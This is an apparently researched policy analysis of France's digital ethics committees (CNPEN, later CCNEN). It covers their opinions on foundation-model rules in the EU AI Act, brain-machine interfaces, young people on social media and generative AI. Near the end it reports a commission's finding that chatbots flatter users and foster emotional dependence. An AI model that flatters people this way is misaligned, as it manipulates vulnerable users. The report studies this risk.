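On 18 November 2023, less than five months after the committee adopted Opinion 7, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for these models instead of specific rules in the Act. Companies would publish technical information on each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body could draw up guidelines. Penalties would follow only repeated breaches of the code. Euractiv (2023),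 which had seen the paper, also reported that the code would start without a system of sanctions.

The three governments mainly argued that the danger comes from how people use AI. In a passage reported by TechInformed, they wrote that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". This was a serious objection to G7 and consistent with the Commission's original design. High-risk status for every generative system would have put a tool for drafting restaurant menus in the same category as one for screening job applicants.

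French politicians also worried about competition. In *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, a communication to the National Assembly's European affairs committee three days before the joint paper, Le Grip (2023) supported European regulation but wanted rules for foundation models to be based on proven risks. She argued that excessive duties so early in the supply chain could prevent a European industry from developing. She also wanted the rules to distinguish technology giants from start-ups. France had a direct interest in this because Mistral AI, a young French company, was building foundation models.

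The CNPEN argued for G7 on the grounds that some problems start in the model itself. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may not know what data the model was trained on or be able to correct its biases. The CNPEN also stressed that large models can behave in ways their own designers do not expect. It therefore held model suppliers responsible alongside the companies that deploy the models. Parliament's negotiators likewise insisted on keeping rules for foundation models in the Act. A voluntary code would have left companies building on these models dependent on the supplier's goodwill.

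The committee and the government agreed on more than their positions on recommendation G7 suggest. Both wanted suppliers to publish the results of bias tests, as the committee had recommended (C5). The committee also wanted legal rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. They disagreed mainly about whether the law should set requirements for the models themselves, and how strict those requirements should be.

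Neither side got what it had asked for in the final Act. The Act did not classify foundation models as high-risk, but it imposed binding duties on their suppliers, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppliers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which resembles the French proposal, but the duties apply even to companies that don't sign the code.

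The government almost certainly knew about the committee's work. Barrot, who had requested the opinion, was still digital minister, and three officials had spoken to the working group. One of them, Avrin, later told members of parliament that high-risk status for all generative AI was debatable because the risk depends on the use. The episode is strong evidence that the committee did not determine France's position on the central question. Officials may have read G7 and found it unconvincing, however, so the episode does not show that they ignored the opinion.

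### Citations

Avrin gave that view to the National Assembly's inquiry into generative AI, whose rapporteurs were Pradal and Rambaud. Their report, *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative en matière de protection des données* (2024), was published in February 2024, seven months after Opinion 7, and contains 33 recommendations. It covers many of the same topics as the opinion, including false answers, watermarks, bias and the division of responsibility between a model's designers and those who build on it. The report does not mention the CNPEN, and its list of people heard includes no representative of the committee.

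They did hear the CNIL, Mistral AI and the Conseil national du numérique, and they cited the Conseil d'État's study of AI in public services. For expertise on generative AI, they pointed to a committee the government had set up in September 2023, less than three months after the CNPEN delivered its opinion on the subject.

Pradal and Rambaud agreed with Avrin on high-risk status. They recommended looking at how many people use a generative system, and whether it poses a systemic risk, before assigning it a risk level. They feared that certification before sale would protect established companies, which had built their models without such constraints. They welcomed the December compromise because it set stricter rules for the largest suppliers without penalising newcomers.

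The National Assembly's European affairs committee also did not cite the CNPEN in the formal list of texts that opens its November 2023 position. The committee listed EU laws, Commission papers and the European data protection authorities' joint opinion on the AI Act. It then sent its position to the Commission and the European Parliament.

The AI Act refers to the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group but not to the CNPEN, which means little because EU laws rarely cite national advisory committees. The CNPEN's absence from Pradal and Rambaud's report is more significant, because they were working in Paris on the same subject and consulted widely.

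## The permanent committee and its first tests

The CNPEN's clearest success was that it continued as a permanent committee, the CCNEN. The Prime Minister signed the decree creating the CCNEN on 23 May 2024, three months after Pradal and Rambaud left the CNPEN out of their report. The decree completed a plan dating from the pilot's launch in 2019. Ministers then took more than fifteen months to appoint the members.

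### The decree

The decree's first article, quoted by Kirchner (2025) in *Libertés de penser et de s’exprimer*, attaches the committee to the Prime Minister. The committee must give opinions on the ethics of digital science, technology and uses, including their social, economic, environmental and educational effects. It must also organise public debates and develop exchanges with similar bodies abroad.

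The President, ministers and other authorities can refer questions to the committee. So can universities and officially recognised foundations, according to the CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024). The committee can still choose its own subjects. But nothing in its remit obliges ministers to consult it or respond to its opinions. It is also less secure than the CCNE, because a new decree could change or abolish the CCNEN, while the CCNE's role in reviewing bioethics law rests on an act of parliament.

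### Fifteen months without a full committee

President Macron dissolved the National Assembly 17 days after the decree, and France had three prime ministers before all the committee's members were appointed, which probably explains part of the delay. Macron appointed Claude Kirchner, who had led the CNPEN, as president on 25 February 2025. The Conseil d'État named its member on 1 April, and the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, named its member on 15 May. The *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (Journal officiel, 2025) appointed the other eighteen. Prime Minister François Bayrou signed it four days before the Assembly voted his government out.

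Several decisions on AI fell in this period:

| Date | Event | The CCNEN at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | No president or members |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's bans begin to apply | No president or members |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris hosts the AI Action Summit | No president or members |
| March–April 2025 | Parliament extends the camera trials; the Constitutional Council strikes the extension down | A president, and one member from 1 April |
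| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI models | A president and two members |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for these models begin; member states are due to name their supervisory authorities | A president and two members |

The summit was the most visible missed opportunity, because no committee could adopt a position. Former CNPEN members could speak at such events as individuals. France chaired the summit with India, and Macron used it to promote €109 billion of planned investment in AI. Governments also negotiated a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Kirchner was appointed two weeks later.

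The camera vote may have mattered more in practice. Opinion 8 had set out how to run and audit a trial, and the official evaluation had just found that the software performed unevenly. A working committee could have reminded parliament of the opinion's advice before the vote.

### Members and resources

Ministers proposed seven of the twenty members. The others came from research bodies, courts and other institutions. The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) gives the full list. Fabien Tarissan sits on the CNIL and Emmanuel Didier on the CCNE, and the CIANum proposed Serena Villata, an AI researcher at the CNRS. The CNPEN had similar links through its members' careers, but the decree now guarantees these institutions a say in who joins.

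At least six members of the new committee had served on the CNPEN: Villata, Raja Chatila, Éric Germain, Alexei Grinbaum, Catherine Tessier and Célia Zolynski. Their presence, and Kirchner's as president, gave the committee experience but less distance from the pilot's work. Members are still unpaid, and the CCNE still handles the committee's administration and finances.

The government also had a new argument for digital ethics. The CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025) presents ethics as a source of trust, competitiveness and French influence. This argument may help the committee get a hearing in ministries concerned with investment, but it would help less when the committee concludes that a profitable product should not be sold.

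Budget records confirm the CCNEN's late start but don't show its costs or activity once it began work. The French government's *Liste des commissions et instances consultatives ou délibératives*, an annex to the 2026 budget bill, lists the committee with 21 members, no costs and no meetings. These figures cover 2022 to 2024, before anyone had been appointed. According to a note in the annex, the committee had not started work and the CCNE was covering its small expenses. A body can also be active without reporting costs. In the same annex, the commission that coins French technical terms reports eleven meetings a year and no costs.

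The annex records how much advisory bodies spend and how often they meet, but not what ministers do with their advice. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés* (2026), a legal survey of independent public bodies that includes the CCNE, examines whether they can act as a check on government through their analyses. Even if such bodies can do so in general, that would not show what effect a particular opinion had.

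Outsiders sometimes report a smaller kind of influence. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a think tank whose members include companies, NGOs and regulators, says it based its new ethics charter on work with Kirchner. The charter changes the think tank's own rules, but the think tank credits Kirchner rather than an opinion of his committee.

### Medical diagnosis and health data

On health, the CNPEN worked with a committee that had an established place in lawmaking, but their two joint opinions came too late for the 2021 bioethics law. The Prime Minister asked for an opinion on medical diagnosis in 2019, nine days before the government presented its bill. An answer within a year or two could have informed parliament's debates. The committees adopted that opinion, Opinion 4, almost 16 months after the law of 2 August 2021, and Opinion 5, on health data platforms, three months later.

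The law had already regulated part of the subject. Doctors who use a medical device based on machine learning must make sure the patient knows about it and, where relevant, learns what the software concluded. Doctors must have access to the data and results, and designers must make the system's operation explainable to users. The law left the health minister to set further details after consulting the CNIL and the Haute Autorité de santé, which evaluates treatments and medical devices, but did not require the minister to consult either ethics committee.

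The opinions could still be useful in training doctors or writing guidance for hospitals. Opinion 4 covered how doctors keep control of a diagnosis reached with the help of software, as well as how patients are informed. Any influence on training or hospital practice would be hard to trace, since a hospital can adopt a practice without citing its source.

### Opinion 10 on brain–machine interfaces

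The next joint opinion, the CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), was better timed. It is the CCNEN's first opinion but is numbered 10 because the new committee continued the CNPEN's series. The CCNE had begun the work on its own initiative with the CNPEN, and the CCNE's involvement probably helped the project continue through the gap between the two digital ethics committees.

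Tessier and Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist on the CCNE, led the working group. In *Neurotechnologies*, Girault (2025) reported 20 hearings and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. The CCNEN adopted the text on 12 February 2026 and the CCNE a week later. The two committees published it on 7 April.

A brain–machine interface turns brain activity into a machine's response, for example by letting a paralysed person move a cursor. Some interfaces need implants, while others read signals through sensors on the head. The opinion also covers devices that change brain activity with electric currents, magnetic fields or ultrasound. The committees saw real benefits for some patients, but considered the benefits outside medicine "at best, very uncertain". Their advice is therefore much stricter for healthy users:

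| Use | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Implants and other invasive techniques | Ban them outside medicine |
| Non-invasive brain stimulators | Treat them as medical devices, with controls on online sales |
| Children and adolescents | Ban neurotechnologies outside medicine and research, including in education and leisure |
| Monitoring at work | Consult staff representatives, run trials, study the impact and compare alternatives |
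| Hiring, promotion and dismissal | Treat the use of neural data as discrimination |
| Gambling, purchases and other financial decisions | Ban devices that respond to recorded brain activity |
| Advertising and recommendation algorithms | Ban the use of neural data |

The committees wanted procedures to protect patients if a manufacturer stops operating, because someone with an implant cannot easily switch to another supplier. They also asked designers to process neural data on the device where possible, test error rates regularly and provide an emergency way out of automatic responses that could be dangerous.

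They recommended treating all neural data as sensitive personal data under EU law, and as potentially enough to identify someone. This would protect recordings with no obvious medical meaning, such as signals from a headset used in a game.

The advice on work is harder to apply. An employer could monitor employees' brain activity after consulting their representatives and testing the system, but could not use the data to assess or dismiss anyone. A manager who knows that an employee's attention is falling may find it hard to ignore this at the next review. The committees wanted to ban brain-controlled betting outright, but not workplace monitoring, which people may be less free to refuse.

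Their most specific proposals concern the Penal Code. The committees wanted Article 225-1 to list neural data among the prohibited grounds for discrimination, whether or not the data concern health. Article 225-3 lets insurers take health into account for some risks, but does not let them use brain-imaging data. The committees wanted to extend this protection to data from other ways of measuring brain activity, such as electrode headsets, which record electrical signals without necessarily producing an image. If parliament adopted this wording, its source would be unusually easy to trace.

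### The bioethics law review

The committees asked the organisers of the 2026 public consultation on bioethics, the États généraux, to put neurotechnologies on the agenda, and they wanted the next bioethics law to cover them too. The CCNE and CCNEN repeated the request in their press release, when debates were already under way. The CCNE was running the consultation, so it was partly making the request to itself.

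The CCNE's synthesis report, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), describes French bioethics as resting on three pillars: the committee, the bioethics laws and the public consultation. Digital ethics has only a committee, but by writing with the CCNE, the CCNEN gains access to the laws and the consultation, at least on subjects that touch on health.

After 330 events with about 20,000 participants, the CCNE published its own conclusions in December 2026 as Opinion 153, which it calls a "compass" for the future law. The CCNE (2026) names neuroscience and AI among the opinion's themes. The announcement does not mention Opinion 10 or the proposed changes to the Penal Code, but it is a short text about a wide-ranging opinion, so the omission is weak evidence that the CCNE dropped them.

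The presence of neuroscience would not prove Opinion 10's influence either, because the 2021 law had already restricted brain imaging and allowed the government to ban dangerous techniques that alter brain activity. It also required parliament's science office to evaluate how the law was working. Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026) therefore cover neurotechnologies and AI in health in *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*. They expect the next revision in 2028. A specific proposal, such as the ban on brain-controlled purchases or the new wording of Article 225-3, would point to Opinion 10.

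The joint work may also gain a supporter at the head of the CCNE. On 4 December 2026, Macron proposed Hervé Chneiweiss as its next president, according to the Élysée's *Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (2026). Chneiweiss was one of two outside members of the group that prepared Opinion 10.

### Young people and social media

The CCNEN entered a more heated debate in February 2026. In January, the National Assembly had voted for a bill to keep children under 15 off social media. The Conseil d'État (2026) had examined a version that would also use age checks to limit access at certain hours and require hosting services to help fight content promoting means of suicide.

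On 23 February 2026 the two ethics committees, the CCNE and the CCNEN, issued a joint statement, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques*. They cited the media regulator's finding that more than four in five people aged 11 to 17 use a large platform every day. They also relied on a report in which the health safety agency ANSES linked the platforms' design to anxiety, depression and poor sleep, among other harms. Recommendation algorithms keep users engaged, and some repeatedly show vulnerable teenagers content that matches their weaknesses.

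The committees wanted states to require default protective settings for young people and simple controls over recommendations. They said this responsibility should fall "only" on designers, not on users or parents. They extended the criticism to generative AI and AI companions.

They stressed the tension between protecting young people and letting them become independent. They recommended balancing the two, but did not say whether parliament should ban under-15s from social media. Germany's ethics council took a clearer position that June. According to Atlantico's *Majorité numérique* (2026), it rejected a general ban for minors and challenged the basis of the French plan.

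*Lettre JTDIA n° 007 Septembre 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Lexing, reported that by September the Constitutional Council had struck down the French limit on minors' access. This made rules on platform design a more promising route, which suits the committees' approach. But the committees had not opposed the ban, and regulating design was not a new idea. Their statement opens with the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law. Their caution also made the statement hard to use in the debate, because supporters and opponents of the ban could both agree with it.

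### The CIANum's study of generative AI

On 20 February 2026, three days before the joint statement, the minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the CIANum to set up a special commission to study generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. Exactly three years earlier, Jean-Noël Barrot had asked the CNPEN for what became Opinion 7. Le Hénanff turned to the CIANum even though the permanent committee now had all its members and had just adopted its first opinion.

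The Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* lists nine commission members. Villata co-chaired the commission with two psychiatrists, and Zolynski was also a member. Both women had belonged to the CNPEN and now sat on the CCNEN. The commission held 55 hearings, compared with seven people heard for Opinion 7, and made 18 recommendations. It delivered its report to the President on 10 November, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

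The commission described three main risks to individuals. People may hand over too much of their thinking to AI, become emotionally dependent on systems that flatter them and seem human, or suffer abuse through deepfakes, which mainly target women. To illustrate the first risk, it cited MIT researchers for the claim that using chatbots for writing reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. The figure comes from a small experiment that measured connections between brain signals, which is not a direct measure of how well people think.

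The commission also looked at effects on democracy, reporting that 73% of French people use generative AI to get information and that 16% had used it to refine their vote in the latest municipal elections. It feared that an "economy of cognition" would follow, in which companies make money from human thought.

Some of this is close to the ethics committees' earlier work. Opinion 7 had warned about users who project feelings or kindness onto chatbots, and the February statement had rejected putting the burden of protection on users and families, as the commission also did. Villata and Zolynski may have brought ideas from one body to another, but so could any of the other members or the people heard. AI companions were also a wide public concern by 2026.

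There were ordinary reasons to choose the CIANum. The DITP, the state's public-service reform directorate, explains that the CIANum helps define France's positions abroad. A special commission could also recruit psychiatrists, whom the CCNEN lacked. But the minister had asked for work clearly within the CCNEN's mandate, and could draw on two of its members without referring the question to the committee.
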